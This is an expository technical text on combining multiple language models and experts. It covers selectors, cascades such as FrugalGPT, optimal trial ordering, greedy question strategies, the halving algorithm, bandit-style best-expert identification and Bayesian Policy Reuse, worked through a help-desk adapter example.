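Shihab and colleagues compared several selectors on the eight models and four benchmarks from their main audit. Two confidence selectors pick the answer that received the highest probability from its own model. One uses the raw probabilities, and the other first adjusts them to fit each model's record. A third learns from all eight confidences together. The verifier also reads the answers.

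| Method | Models run | ARC-Challenge, % | HellaSwag, % | GSM8K, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the benchmark | 1 | 87.3 | 65.7 | 66.0 | 60.7 |
| Best router | 1 | 88.7 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 63.0 |
| Raw confidence | 8 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 54.5 | 58.0 |
| Adjusted confidence | 8 | 87.7 | 67.3 | 58.5 | 60.7 |
| Learned from all confidences | 8 | 88.0 | 67.7 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| Vote | 8 | 85.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 54.0 |
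| Verifier | 8 | 89.3 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| Oracle | 8 | 97.0 | 93.7 | 86.0 | 91.3 |

Running all eight models beat the one-call router only with the verifier on ARC-Challenge, by two questions out of 300. Averaged over the four benchmarks, every selector scored lower than using the best model for each benchmark. With these selectors b is smaller than r, so running every model would still be worse even if the calls were free. The models are small, and a stronger verifier might change the result, particularly in school mathematics, where checking a calculation is often easier than finding it.

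A ranking model can also do well on one kind of query and poorly on another. Iyengar tested picking the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models. This gave 86–93% on MATH-500, against about 81% with accept-or-reject judges, but about 43% on GPQA, which was worse than a single call to a judge. A company would have to test its ranking model on a graded sample of its own queries before trusting it.

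*LLM-Blender* (2023) was an early system that runs every model. It ranks the finished answers by comparing them in pairs, then has another model fuse the best into a new answer. Its average rank among twelve methods was 3.2, compared with 3.9 for the best single model. Fusion can produce an answer that none of the experts gave, so the limit of 1 − β doesn't apply.

### Cascades

A cascade runs the experts in turn and stops early. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, introduced the version that most later work on language models builds on. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes its parts. A small text model, trained on graded answers, reads the query and an answer and gives the answer a score. An optimiser chooses the order of the models and an acceptance threshold for each step. A new query then goes through these steps:

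1. The first model, usually a cheap one, answers.
2. The scorer rates the answer.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the user gets this answer and the cascade stops.
4. Otherwise the next model answers, and so on to the last.

FrugalGPT matched the best single model of its day at up to 98% lower cost, though the saving on one of its benchmarks was 80%.

For two models with prices c₁ and c₂, a scoring cost s, and a share e of queries that go on to the second model, the average cost is c₁ + s + e·c₂. This is less than always using the second model if

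e < 1 − (c₁ + s)/c₂

If the first model and the scorer together cost a tenth as much as the second model, the cascade saves money as long as fewer than 90% of queries go on to the second model. If they cost half as much, the limit is 50%. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) notes that each escalation requires another full model run, so savings shrink when the small model often fails.

Saving money is worth little if the scorer accepts bad answers. Josef Chen built a cascade from GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.8, using agreement among five samples from the small model as the score. A right answer outscored a wrong one about 90% of the time. The cascade was 12 points more accurate than randomly dividing queries between the two models at the same cost. As Chen added noise to the score until it was no better than chance, the advantage fell to about one point.

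Moslem and Kelleher describe several other sources for the score. In AutoMix, the small model checks its own answer. In one cascade for programming, each model writes tests along with its code, and the cascade escalates when too few tests pass. CRE-Router combines a router with a cascade. It picks a model for the query's cluster, then checks the answer only if that model is cheap.

A cascade can return a wrong answer that an imperfect checker accepts. If it tries experts in random order and returns the first accepted answer, it is exactly as accurate as running every expert and picking at random among the accepted answers. With ten experts and a 5% rate of false acceptance, both methods are 80% accurate, but the cascade averages 4.8 runs instead of ten. Trying the right specialist earlier improves accuracy and reduces the number of runs. A specialist in position j runs only if the checker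 has rejected all j − 1 wrong answers before it, which has probability 0.95^(j−1), or 90% in third place and 63% in tenth. Late acceptances also deserve some suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that when one model makes repeated attempts, an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false positive.

Running models in a fixed order and stopping at a fixed threshold is usually not optimal. In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) derive a better rule, which compares stopping with every possible continuation after each answer. It considers them all because the next model may be poor at this query and the one after it excellent. Their method, *cascade routing*, can also skip and reorder models. It improved on routing and cascading alone by up to 8% on one benchmark and 14% on another. It depends on good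 estimates of answer quality, both before and after each model runs.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLCascadeRouter*, trained a policy by reinforcement learning to choose directly between stopping and calling another model, with at most three calls. They tested it with thirteen models on ten benchmarks:

| Method | Average score, % | Cost (GPT-5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 65.1 | 1.00 |
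| FrugalGPT | 66.4 | 1.00 |
| Avengers-Pro, one routed call | 67.8 | 1.09 |
| RLCascadeRouter, accuracy only | 68.8 | 1.44 |
| RLCascadeRouter, a cheaper setting | 67.3 | 0.68 |

The cheaper setting looks more useful, since Avengers-Pro cost 26% more for about the same score. The more expensive setting's lead is less secure, because about half of it comes from four extra successes on what appear to be 84 tool-use tasks. The policy's input also identifies the benchmark each query comes from, which is a task label.

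### Which expert should go first?

Suppose experts are run one at a time until a perfect checker accepts an answer. If exactly one expert will succeed, and expert i has probability pᵢ of being that one and costs cᵢ to run, then running them in decreasing order of pᵢ/cᵢ gives the lowest average cost.

To see why, take two neighbours in the order, i and j, and let S be the probability that the search reaches the first of them. The pair's expected cost is cᵢS + cⱼ(S − pᵢ) if i runs first and cⱼS + cᵢ(S − pⱼ) if j runs first. The expected cost of the rest of the order is the same either way. So i should go first if cⱼpᵢ > cᵢpⱼ, or equivalently if pᵢ/cᵢ > pⱼ/cⱼ. Any order that breaks this rule has two neighbours that can be swapped to lower its expected cost.

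| Expert | p | Cost in cents | p per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.083 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 |

The rule gives the order B, C, A, which costs 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.6 cents on average. Starting with the cheapest expert (C, B, A) costs 5.8 cents, and starting with the most likely (A, B, C) costs 7.1 cents.

The same exchange works if the experts succeed independently of one another. If their failures are correlated, the probabilities have to change after each failure. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier cascade, TREACLE, that tries models in a fixed order based on the ratio of accuracy to cost. Iyengar tested a version that updates the probabilities after every rejection, then picks the model most likely, per unit of cost, to give a correct answer that is accepted. On programming problems, most of the benefit came from stopping at the first accepted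 answer and using the saved budget on unsolved problems. Switching models added only 0.19 points on average, which could be due to chance.

### Stopping weak attempts early

A system could run every expert briefly, judge the openings of their answers, and finish only the best one. This would take much less compute than running every expert in full. With twenty experts and a right answer worth 100 calls, full runs have to raise accuracy by 19 percentage points to justify the 19 extra calls. If an opening is a twentieth of an answer, running only the openings first has to raise accuracy by just under one point, not counting the compute needed to judge them.

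Researchers have tested stopping weak candidates early mostly on several drafts from one model. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) describes a method that starts many responses, scores them partway with a reward model and stops the weakest. It relies on partial scores ranking responses roughly as final scores would. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) presents a version without a reward model, in which the model estimates early which of its N drafts is best and stops the rest. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) applies a scorer for reasoning steps in the middle of a draft, but calls reliable early judgement an open problem, since an argument's quality often depends on its whole structure.

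*Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) describes a method closer to choosing between experts. One model writes a draft, and a judge assesses several prefixes of it in a single pass. The system keeps as much of the draft as the judge approves, and another model continues from there. If an expert that needs little compute fails, part of its draft can still be used.

Choosing among different specialists by judging the openings of their answers is still mostly a proposal, including in Lu and colleagues' work on the routing plateau. One expert may state its conclusion at once while another restates the problem first, and a scorer could easily mistake that difference in style for one in quality. Reasoning models may also show signs of a wrong attempt too late to save much computation, as in the study of Qwen3-8B.

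## How few trials are enough when each result is clear?

Trying the N experts in a pool one at a time until one succeeds takes at most N trials, and usually fewer. The number depends on how much each result rules out and on what information the router has at the start. The analysis is simplest when exactly one expert is right and the check for success is always accurate. Noisy results require repeated trials and a different analysis.

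Suppose a manufacturer's help desk has 64 adapters, one for each machine it sells. A customer describes a fault without naming the machine. Only that machine's adapter produces a working fix, and the customer can tell at once whether a fix works.

### When a trial shows only success or failure

If nothing favours any adapter beforehand, the desk needs 32.5 trials on average and 64 at worst, and no strategy does better. To prove this, take any strategy that uses no random numbers and never repeats an adapter. Until the search ends, every result is a failure, so the strategy never learns anything that could change its next choice. It therefore amounts to a fixed order of the 64 adapters. The right one is equally likely to be in each place, so the average number of trials is

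(1 + 2 + … + 64) / 64 = 65/2 = 32.5

In the worst case, the right adapter comes last. Repeating a failed adapter only adds trials. Choosing the order at random doesn't lower the average, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed orders that all have the same average. But shuffling the order makes the average 32.5 trials for every machine, so no customer is always at the end of the list.

Jamieson (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, calls this kind of problem a needle in a haystack and puts the worst case at N − 1 tests, or 63 here. After 63 failures only one adapter is left, so the desk knows it is the right one. The desk still has to run that adapter to get the fix, which brings the total to 64 runs.

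Identifying one of 64 equally likely adapters takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information, and the first trial provides only about 0.12 bits on average. The search is much shorter if several adapters would work. If k of the N adapters work and the order is random, finding the first one takes (N + 1)/(k + 1) trials on average. With 64 adapters, that is 21.7 trials if two work and 7.2 if eight do.

### When a test rules out half the candidates

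The desk could ask the customer questions instead. If 32 of the 64 machines have a display, asking about the display leaves 32 candidates whatever the answer. Six questions that each halve the candidates leave one machine, so the desk then runs only one adapter.

No strategy of yes-or-no questions can guarantee identifying one of 64 machines in fewer than six questions. Jamieson's proof represents the strategy as a tree in which each question splits into two branches. A tree that is d questions deep has at most 2ᵈ endpoints, and 64 machines need 64 different endpoints, so d must be at least 6. For N machines, the minimum is log₂ N, rounded up.

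The saving depends on questions that can be answered without running the experts. The six questions meet this condition because someone already knows which machines have a display. If the desk instead ran 32 adapters, checked whether any of their fixes worked, and then searched within the successful or untested half, it would still need six rounds, but it would take 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63 runs.

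Real questions rarely split the candidates evenly. A greedy strategy asks whichever question divides the remaining probability most evenly. If a question separates equally likely candidates into groups of a and b, the expected number it rules out is

2ab / (a + b)

A 32–32 split rules out 32 candidates on average, and a 16–48 split rules out 24. Trying a single adapter is a 1–63 split, which rules out about two.

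Greedy splitting isn't always optimal, because a question that splits the candidates well now may leave groups that are hard to split later. However, Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proves a limit on how much worse it can be. If the best strategy needs Q\* questions on average, the greedy one needs at most

4 · Q\* · ln(1 / smallest probability)

For 64 equally likely machines, the factor multiplying Q\* is 4 ln 64 ≈ 16.6. If the best strategy needs six questions, the guaranteed limit for the greedy strategy is about 100. But any strategy whose questions each rule out at least one machine averages at most 32.5 questions, so the guarantee is useless for this help desk. Even when perfect halving is possible, the guarantee becomes informative only above roughly 420 candidates.

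*A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) gives a different factor for equally likely candidates, 6 · log N / log Q\*. With a million candidates (N) and a best strategy that averages 1,000 questions (Q\*), this factor is 12, while Dasgupta's is 55. The greedy strategy is therefore relatively safe when even the best strategy needs many questions.

When candidates have very unequal probabilities, the greedy strategy can need many more questions than the best one. In one case from a family Dasgupta describes, there are 65 candidates, and the best strategy averages fewer than three questions while the greedy one averages at least 16. The least likely candidate has a probability of about one in nine billion. A known fix is to raise very small probabilities to roughly 1/N², where N is the number of candidates, before choosing questions. This keeps the greedy strategy's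 average within a factor proportional to log N of the best average.

### Why greedy splitting works, and where it fails

The expression 2ab/(a + b) can only fall when a or b falls, so the number of candidates a question is expected to rule out never increases as other answers shrink the list. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) gave that name to the general property that the expected gain from a test never increases as more results come in.

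This property explains why a greedy strategy can't be arbitrarily bad when the candidates are equally likely. If some strategy rules out 63 machines in a few questions, at least one of those questions must rule out many on average. That question would have been at least as useful at the start, so the greedy strategy's first question must be too. The full proof repeats this argument for the groups that remain, which is harder because some may need more questions than average.

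Golovin and Krause applied the idea to many other problems and claimed a general guarantee. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, report that other researchers found a flaw in the proof, and that Golovin and Krause then published a weaker bound of (1 + ln Q)², where Q is the total score that the tests must reach. Harris and Nagarajan disprove the weaker bound.

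Their counterexample can be read as a pool of four experts, with the search ending at the first success. Q is then 1, so the bound would make the greedy strategy optimal. Four hidden conditions each hold with probability 0.278, independently of one another:

| Expert | Succeeds if | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | condition 1 or 2 holds | 1 |
| B | condition 3 or 4 holds | 1 |
| C | condition 1 or 3 holds | 1 |
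| D | always | 3.6 |

Experts A, B and C each start with a 48% chance of success. The greedy strategy picks the expert with the highest chance of success per unit of cost, so a tiny discount on C is enough to make it try C first. If C fails, conditions 1 and 3 don't hold, so the chances of A and B both drop to 28%. The greedy order C, A, B, D costs 2.88 on average, while A, B, D costs 2.50. So when experts' failures are related, the greedy strategy can cost 15% more than necessary, even if the router updates every probability correctly after each failure. A computer search found a similar case in which it costs 30% more than necessary.

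In *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022) prove a similar bound for identifying one of N equally likely candidates. The greedy strategy costs at most 4(1 + ln(N − 1)) times the optimum. For 64 candidates the factor is 20.6, slightly worse than Dasgupta's, but the theorem also covers tests with different costs and more than two possible results.

### Following the majority of experts that have never been wrong

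Some customers ask many questions about the same machine. Suppose each has a yes-or-no answer, every adapter answers it, and the customer later learns the correct answer. Suppose also that the adapter for that machine is always right. The *halving algorithm* gives the customer the majority answer among the adapters that have never been wrong.

A router that follows the majority of the surviving adapters, and drops those that are wrong, makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N adapters. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the surviving adapters are wrong and get dropped. If N is 64, at most 64/2ᵐ adapters survive after m mistakes. The right adapter always survives, so 64/2ᵐ is at least 1 and m is at most 6. The proof also works for questions with more than two possible answers. If the largest group of adapters is wrong, the group with the correct answer is no larger, so at most half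 of the adapters survive.

A lone specialist can easily be outvoted in a single majority vote. Here the task stays the same from one question to the next, so the router can track which adapters have failed, and the specialist eventually wins.

The halving algorithm reduces mistakes but not runs, because every surviving adapter has to answer every question. If one adapter drops out at each question, the desk needs 64 + 63 + … + 2 = 2,079 runs to find the right one, perhaps without giving a wrong answer. Even if half drop out each time, it needs 64 + 32 + … + 2 = 126 runs. The desk could instead run one adapter and replace it when it makes a mistake. That takes one run per question, but it can lead to many more mistakes.

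Random choices can lower the expected number of mistakes further. Brânzei and Peres (2018), in *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert*, compare several rules:

| Rule | Adapters run per question | Limit on mistakes with N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one adapter until it errs, in random order | 1 | 31.5 expected |
| Follow the majority of survivors | all survivors | 6 |
| Follow a random survivor | all survivors | 3.7 expected |
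| Follow the majority with a probability that depends on its size | all survivors | 3 expected |

The first row is a simple calculation added for comparison, and the other limits come from their paper. When a majority contains a share x of the survivors, the last rule follows it with probability 1 + log₄ x. It tosses a fair coin when the survivors are evenly split and follows a three-quarters majority 79% of the time. No rule can guarantee an expected number of mistakes below three, because the survivors could split evenly six times with a coin toss deciding the correct answer each time, and any guess would then be wrong half the time.

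Following a random survivor still takes many runs, even though only one adapter's answer reaches the customer, because the desk needs the other answers to find out which adapters were wrong. Seeing every answer cuts the expected number of mistakes from 31.5 to 3.7 (first and third rows).

The bound on expected mistakes rises if even the best expert makes a mistake. For 64 experts, Brânzei and Peres give a bound of about 6.4 expected mistakes when the best expert makes one, compared with three when one expert is perfect.

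The customer may learn only that an answer was wrong, not what the right answer was. With yes-or-no questions this makes no difference. With k possible answers, the desk can still follow the largest group of survivors, which contains at least 1/k of them, and drop that group if its answer fails. The number of mistakes is then at most

ln N / ln(k / (k − 1))

For 64 adapters, this is six mistakes when there are two possible answers, 14 when there are four, and 39 when there are ten. If all 64 adapters give different answers, each failure rules out only one, and the desk is back to eliminating them one at a time.

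### When correct answers are expensive

Finding out the correct answer might require a technician's visit. Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, study a system that can choose whether to ask for the correct answer. They count a mistake only when the system answers wrongly without asking.

If the desk asks whenever the surviving adapters disagree, it makes no mistakes by this count. Each request rules out at least one adapter, so 63 requests are always enough. The harder case is a smaller budget, such as an average of L = 20 requests over T = 10,000 questions. The simplest method asks at random, with probability L/T, whenever the survivors disagree. Its expected number of mistakes is at most

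(T − L) · log₂ N / L ≈ 2,994

This bound is high, but Helmbold and Panizza also prove that any method that follows the majority can be made to average at least 2T/(9L) ≈ 111 mistakes. Suppose the questions are split into 60 blocks of about 167, each assigned to a different adapter that says yes within its block while all the others say no. One of these 60 adapters is chosen at random to be the right one, and the desk isn't told which. With 20 requests on average, the desk has at most a one-in-three chance of asking anything during the right adapter's block. Otherwise it follows the majority and gets the whole block wrong, so the average is at least 2/3 × 167 ≈ 111.

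A specialist that disagrees with the others only on one rare kind of question is therefore hard to find with few checked answers. Helmbold and Panizza do slightly better than random asking by requesting checks more often when the survivors are evenly split, since either answer then removes about half of them. This reduces the number of technician visits, but every surviving adapter still has to answer every question.

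### When a router supplies the odds

A router may know something about the machine from the customer's description. Suppose it gives each adapter a probability of being the right one, and sort these so that p₁ is the largest. If all adapters cost the same, trying them in this order minimises the average number of trials, by the same swapping argument that gave the order p/c for unequal costs. The expected number of trials, or guesses, is each adapter's place in the order times its probability, added up:

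E[G] = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + N·p_N

Suppose the router gives the first adapter 0.7, the next two 0.1 each, and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 61.

| Place in the order | Total probability | Average place | Contribution to E[G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 4 to 64 | 0.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| All | 1.0 | | 4.6 |

The average is 4.6 trials instead of 32.5, although the worst case is still 64. The right adapter is among the 61 unlikely ones only one time in ten, but those cases account for 74% of the average.

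Stopping after three trials would find the right adapter for 90% of customers and take 1.5 trials on average. Continuing to the end would help the other 10% but add an average of 3.1 trials across all customers, so each additional customer helped takes 31 extra trials. Continuing is worthwhile only if a working fix for one customer justifies more than 31 trials.

The table also shows which router improvements would save the most trials. If the router always picked the right adapter when it was among the top three, but the right adapter was still in the tail in 10% of cases, the average would fall only to 0.9 + 3.4 = 4.3 trials. Correctly moving half of the tail's probability to the first adapter would lower the average to 2.95. A router used this way should therefore aim to keep the right expert out of the tail, even if it doesn't always rank that expert first.

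### Estimating the number of guesses

Entropy is the usual measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proves that if H is at least 2 bits, then

E[G] ≥ 2ᴴ/4 + 1

For 64 equally likely adapters, H is 6 bits and the bound is 17, about half the true value of 32.5. For the router's probabilities, H is about 1.95 bits, slightly too low for the theorem to apply. Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues (2021) later found the best possible inequality of this type for large entropies and refined it for a finite number of candidates.

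Massey also shows that entropy gives no useful upper limit on the number of guesses. Suppose one expert has probability 0.99 and a million others share the remaining 0.01 equally. The entropy is only about 0.28 bits, but the average number of guesses is about 5,001. Entropy is closer to the number of yes-or-no questions needed when each question can split the candidates in any way. A long tail of unlikely experts adds far more guesses than questions, because each wrong guess rules out only one expert.

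Erdal Arikan published bounds in 1996 that handle the tail better. They use the quantity

A = (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_N)²

and for the best order they give

A / (1 + ln N) ≤ E[G] ≤ A

The upper bound holds because every expert j that comes no later than expert i in the order has pⱼ ≥ pᵢ, so √(pⱼ/pᵢ) is at least 1. The sum of √(pⱼ/pᵢ) over all experts j is therefore at least expert i's place in the order. Multiplying this sum by pᵢ and adding over i gives A. The lower bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which shows that A is at most E[G] × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), and the sum in brackets is at most 1 + ln N.

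For the router's probabilities, A is about 15.5, so the bounds put the average between 3.0 and 15.5, and the true value is 4.6. The square roots give small probabilities more weight, and the 61 unlikely adapters contribute 2.47 of the 3.94 inside the brackets. The bounds are useful for proving results about pools too large to list. With 64 known probabilities, it is easy to compute the exact average instead.

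### When there is no limit on the number of candidates

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search over all possible computer programs. His *universal search* runs the programs side by side, because a wrong program could run forever and block the ones after it. A program of ℓ bits gets about 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. A checker tests each answer, and the search stops at the first correct one.

If a program of ℓ bits finds the answer in t steps, universal search runs for about 2^ℓ · t steps in total before that program has had its t steps. Up to a constant factor and the time spent checking, the search therefore takes at most 2^ℓ times as long as the program takes alone. For 64 programs of six bits each, the factor is 64, the same as the worst case at the help desk. For a program of 100 bits, which is still very short, it is about 10³⁰. The theorem is remarkable because one method comes within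 a fixed factor of every program, but the factor is far too large for practical use.

The same idea works for a finite pool whose experts might never stop. If expert i gets a share sᵢ of the computing time and needs t steps, it finishes after t/sᵢ steps in total. The average total is lowest when the shares are proportional to √pᵢ, and it then equals A · t, with A as in Arikan's bounds. For the router's probabilities, this average is 15.5 t. It falls by about 70%, to 4.6 t, if the desk knows how long a successful run takes and can therefore tell when to give up on each adapter.

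In 2008, Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan studied the related problem of how one computer can get help from another whose language it doesn't know. Their universal strategy tries possible protocols, starting with simple ones, and drops a protocol when feedback shows it isn't working. If the feedback is reliable, the strategy succeeds whenever some protocol would. But the work required can again grow as 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the protocol that works.

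In general, no strategy can avoid this many trials, because the other computer might require a password. Suppose it responds only to the right k-bit password. Each wrong attempt then rules out only one possibility, so finding the password takes (2ᵏ + 1)/2 attempts on average. That is 32.5 attempts for six bits and about 550 billion for 40 bits. A faster strategy needs either some idea of which passwords are likely or feedback that rules out many at once.

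Juba and Santosh Vempala showed in 2011 that, for simple goals repeated over many sessions, finding a universal strategy is equivalent to online learning with a limited number of mistakes, where each failed session counts as one mistake. If the right response is always yes or no and follows one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, the halving algorithm fails in at most 100 sessions. But it would have to evaluate up to 2¹⁰⁰ rules in each session, so a practical strategy needs a learning algorithm that doesn't check every rule separately. Such algorithms exist for some structured families, including rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Conversely, if no algorithm can learn a family of rules with few mistakes, no universal strategy can achieve these goals with few failed sessions.

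## How few trials are enough when results are noisy?

When results are clear, one failure is enough to rule out an expert, but most real trials are less reliable. Suppose a help desk customer reports one fault after another on the same machine, so the latent task stays the same across trials. The right adapter fixes 90% of the faults, while the wrong ones fix 30% because some faults have the same cure on every machine. The desk therefore has to repeat trials, and the number it needs depends mainly on whether running one adapter provides information about the others.

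### When the experts are unrelated

If running one expert gives no information about the others, the simplest method is to run each of the N experts m times and keep the one with the best average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of m independent results between 0 and 1 is at least t above the true success rate is at most exp(−2t²m). The same limit holds for being at least t below it.

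Take an expert whose success rate is more than ε below the best one's. It can finish ahead only if its own average is at least ε/2 too high or the best expert's average is at least ε/2 too low. Each of these has a probability of at most exp(−ε²m/2). The pool contains fewer than N such experts, so the chance that any of them wins is at most

2N · exp(−ε²m/2)

Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for m gives

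m = (2/ε²) · ln(2N/δ)

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) give this proof in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems*. In a *bandit* problem, each trial shows only the chosen option's result. With ten experts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is 200 × ln 400, or about 1,200 runs of each expert and 12,000 in total. The chosen expert then has at least a 95% chance of being within ten percentage points of the best.

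Halving ε quadruples these numbers. Raising N from 10 to 100 increases the runs per expert only to about 1,660, but the total rises to 166,000 because the desk has to run ten times as many experts.

### Dropping weak experts early

Running every expert equally often wastes trials on those that are plainly poor. In *successive elimination*, the desk runs each surviving expert once per round and drops any whose average trails the leader's by more than a margin that shrinks as the averages become more reliable. An expert whose success rate is Δ below the best one's survives for roughly 1/Δ² rounds, times a logarithmic factor, so the total number of trials depends on the sum of 1/Δ² over every expert except the best.

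The number of trials needed to find the best expert grows roughly with the sum of 1/gap² over the other experts, where each gap is the difference between that expert's success rate and the best one's. If the best of ten experts succeeds 90% of the time and the other nine 80%, the sum is 900. If one rival succeeds 80% of the time and the other eight only 30%, the sum is about 122. The second pool needs far fewer trials, and most of them go to separating the top two experts.

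Even-Dar and colleagues also describe *median elimination*, which drops the worse half of the experts in each round. Later rounds run each remaining expert more times, but the number of experts halves, so the total number of runs per round keeps falling. The total across all rounds grows as N/ε² · ln(1/δ), without the extra factor of ln N. But the published constants are so large that the simple method needs fewer runs for any pool that could exist. With ten experts and the settings above, the first round of median elimination alone takes about 30,600 runs of each expert.

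No method can avoid a total that grows with N when the experts are unrelated. Jamieson sketches the argument. Take a poor expert j and imagine a second world in which j is slightly better than the current best and everything else is the same. A reliable method must give different answers in the two worlds, but only trials of j can tell them apart. Expert j therefore needs on the order of 1/Δ² trials, and the same goes for every other expert that isn't the best. For results that follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the average total is at least

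2 · ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ 1/Δ²

With δ = 0.05, that comes to about 3,800 trials for the pool with nine close rivals and 520 for the pool with one. Pass-or-fail scores vary less, so they need fewer trials, but the sum still has a term for every expert.

Existing methods leave little room for improvement. According to *Open Problem* (2016), the best published methods of the time exceeded the lower bound, apart from constants, only by a term that grows with ln ln(1/Δ), which rises from 0.8 to 1.9 as the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to a tenth of a point. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) derives the ideal share of trials for each expert. Its method, Track-and-Stop, estimates these shares as it runs, and the number of trials it needs approaches the minimum as δ approaches zero.

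Sometimes experts arrive in a stream, and there are too many to test them all. *Picking the Best Expert from a Sequence* (Bergman and Rivest, 1995) covers this case when the distribution of error rates is unknown and the total number of trials is fixed. With a thousand trials, a tester could try ten experts 100 times each, with a standard error of up to 0.05, or 100 experts ten times each, with a standard error of up to 0.16. The larger sample probably contains a better expert, but the tester is less likely to recognise it. The paper proves a bound on the expected error rate of the expert that one algorithm picks. Another algorithm, which uses a sequential ratio test, has no better guarantee but did better in the paper's experiments. This test stops once the evidence for or against an expert is strong enough, so it uses few trials on poor experts.

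### When one trial informs about every expert

Past records can relate the experts to each other. Suppose the customer owns machine X or machine Y, with even odds, and the records show that adapter A fixes 90% of the faults on X and 30% of those on Y. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of X by 0.9/0.3 = 3 after each success and by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 after each failure:

| Trial of adapter A | Result | Odds of X to Y |
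|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | | 1 |
| 1 | success | 3 |
| 2 | success | 9 |
| 3 | failure | 1.3 |
| 4 | success | 3.9 |
| 5 | success | 11.6 |
| 6 | success | 35 |
| 7 | success | 104 |

If the machine is X, each trial raises the log odds by 0.9 · ln 3 − 0.1 · ln 7 ≈ 0.79 on average. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to log odds of 4.6, so reaching them takes about 4.6/0.79 ≈ 5.8 trials. The exact average is about 6.5, because the odds move in jumps and overshoot the target. The trials also show that the adapter for Y is probably wrong, even though the desk never ran it.

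More machines need surprisingly few additional trials, as long as the trials can tell the machines apart. Suppose that each adapter's first step makes a status light come on 90% of the time on half of the machines and 30% of the time on the other half, and that the halves differ from adapter to adapter. A trial separates two machines if the light behaves differently on them. After s separating trials, the chance that a particular wrong machine looks at least as likely as the true one is at most qˢ, where

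q = √(0.9 × 0.3) + √(0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.78

This is the Bhattacharyya bound, a standard result in statistics. There are N − 1 wrong machines, so the chance that any of them looks at least as likely as the true one is at most (N − 1) · qˢ. Keeping this below δ takes

s = ln((N − 1)/δ) / ln(1/q)

separating trials. For 64 machines and a 1% risk, s is 36. If half of all trials separate any given pair, the desk needs 72 trials in total, and a pool ten times as large adds only about 19 more. If the desk instead treated the 64 adapters as unrelated and used the formula from Hoeffding's inequality, it would need about 3,400 runs for the same 1% risk.

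This calculation depends heavily on the light. Without it, the desk sees only whether a fix worked, and each adapter fixes 90% of the faults on its own machine and 30% on every other. A trial of adapter A then separates X from the rest but can't separate any two of the others. The desk has to test adapters more or less one at a time, so the number of trials again grows in proportion to N. Few trials are enough only if the records are good and the experts behave differently on many of the tasks they weren't made for.

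### Bayesian Policy Reuse

*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) builds a complete algorithm around this update. The experts are control policies in a library. Two tasks belong to the same *type* if each policy scores about the same on both. In an offline phase, the agent learns which type each practice task belongs to and runs every policy on sample tasks of every type. It records how much reward each policy earns on each type and which *signals* each pairing of policy and type produces. A signal is anything observable that correlates with performance, such as the sequence of events during a run, the intermediate rewards or the final score.

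The agent then meets a new task without a label and proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a belief, which is a probability for each known type.
2. It chooses a policy using the belief and the recorded rewards.
3. It runs that policy for a whole episode and observes the signal.
4. It multiplies each type's probability by the recorded chance of that signal, given the policy and the type, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.
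5. It returns to step 2 until the trials run out.

In this method, people label the tasks during the offline phase but not afterwards. A language model that infers its task from examples in a prompt does something similar without an explicit list of types.

In the second step, always choosing the policy with the highest expected reward can leave the agent stuck, because that policy may produce the same signal on several types. Rosman and colleagues compare six rules that explore more. One draws a type at random according to the agent's belief and runs the best policy for that type. Another, *expected improvement*, favours policies that are likely to beat the best reward currently expected. A third, the *knowledge gradient*, estimates how much one more observation would improve the next choice and multiplies that by the number of trials left, so it explores more at the beginning than near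 the end.

In the simplest of the three simulated experiments, a robot golfer has four clubs and only three shots from the same spot. It can't measure the distance to the hole, and after each shot it observes only a rough category, such as "20 to 50 yards too far". It has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. On a new hole at 179 yards, it first used the club with the longest range and overshot by 35 yards. That result fitted the 170-yard hole best, so it switched to the club with an average range of 180 yards, the right choice, and kept it. Over 100 random holes, the second shot landed within 10 to 15 yards of the hole on average.

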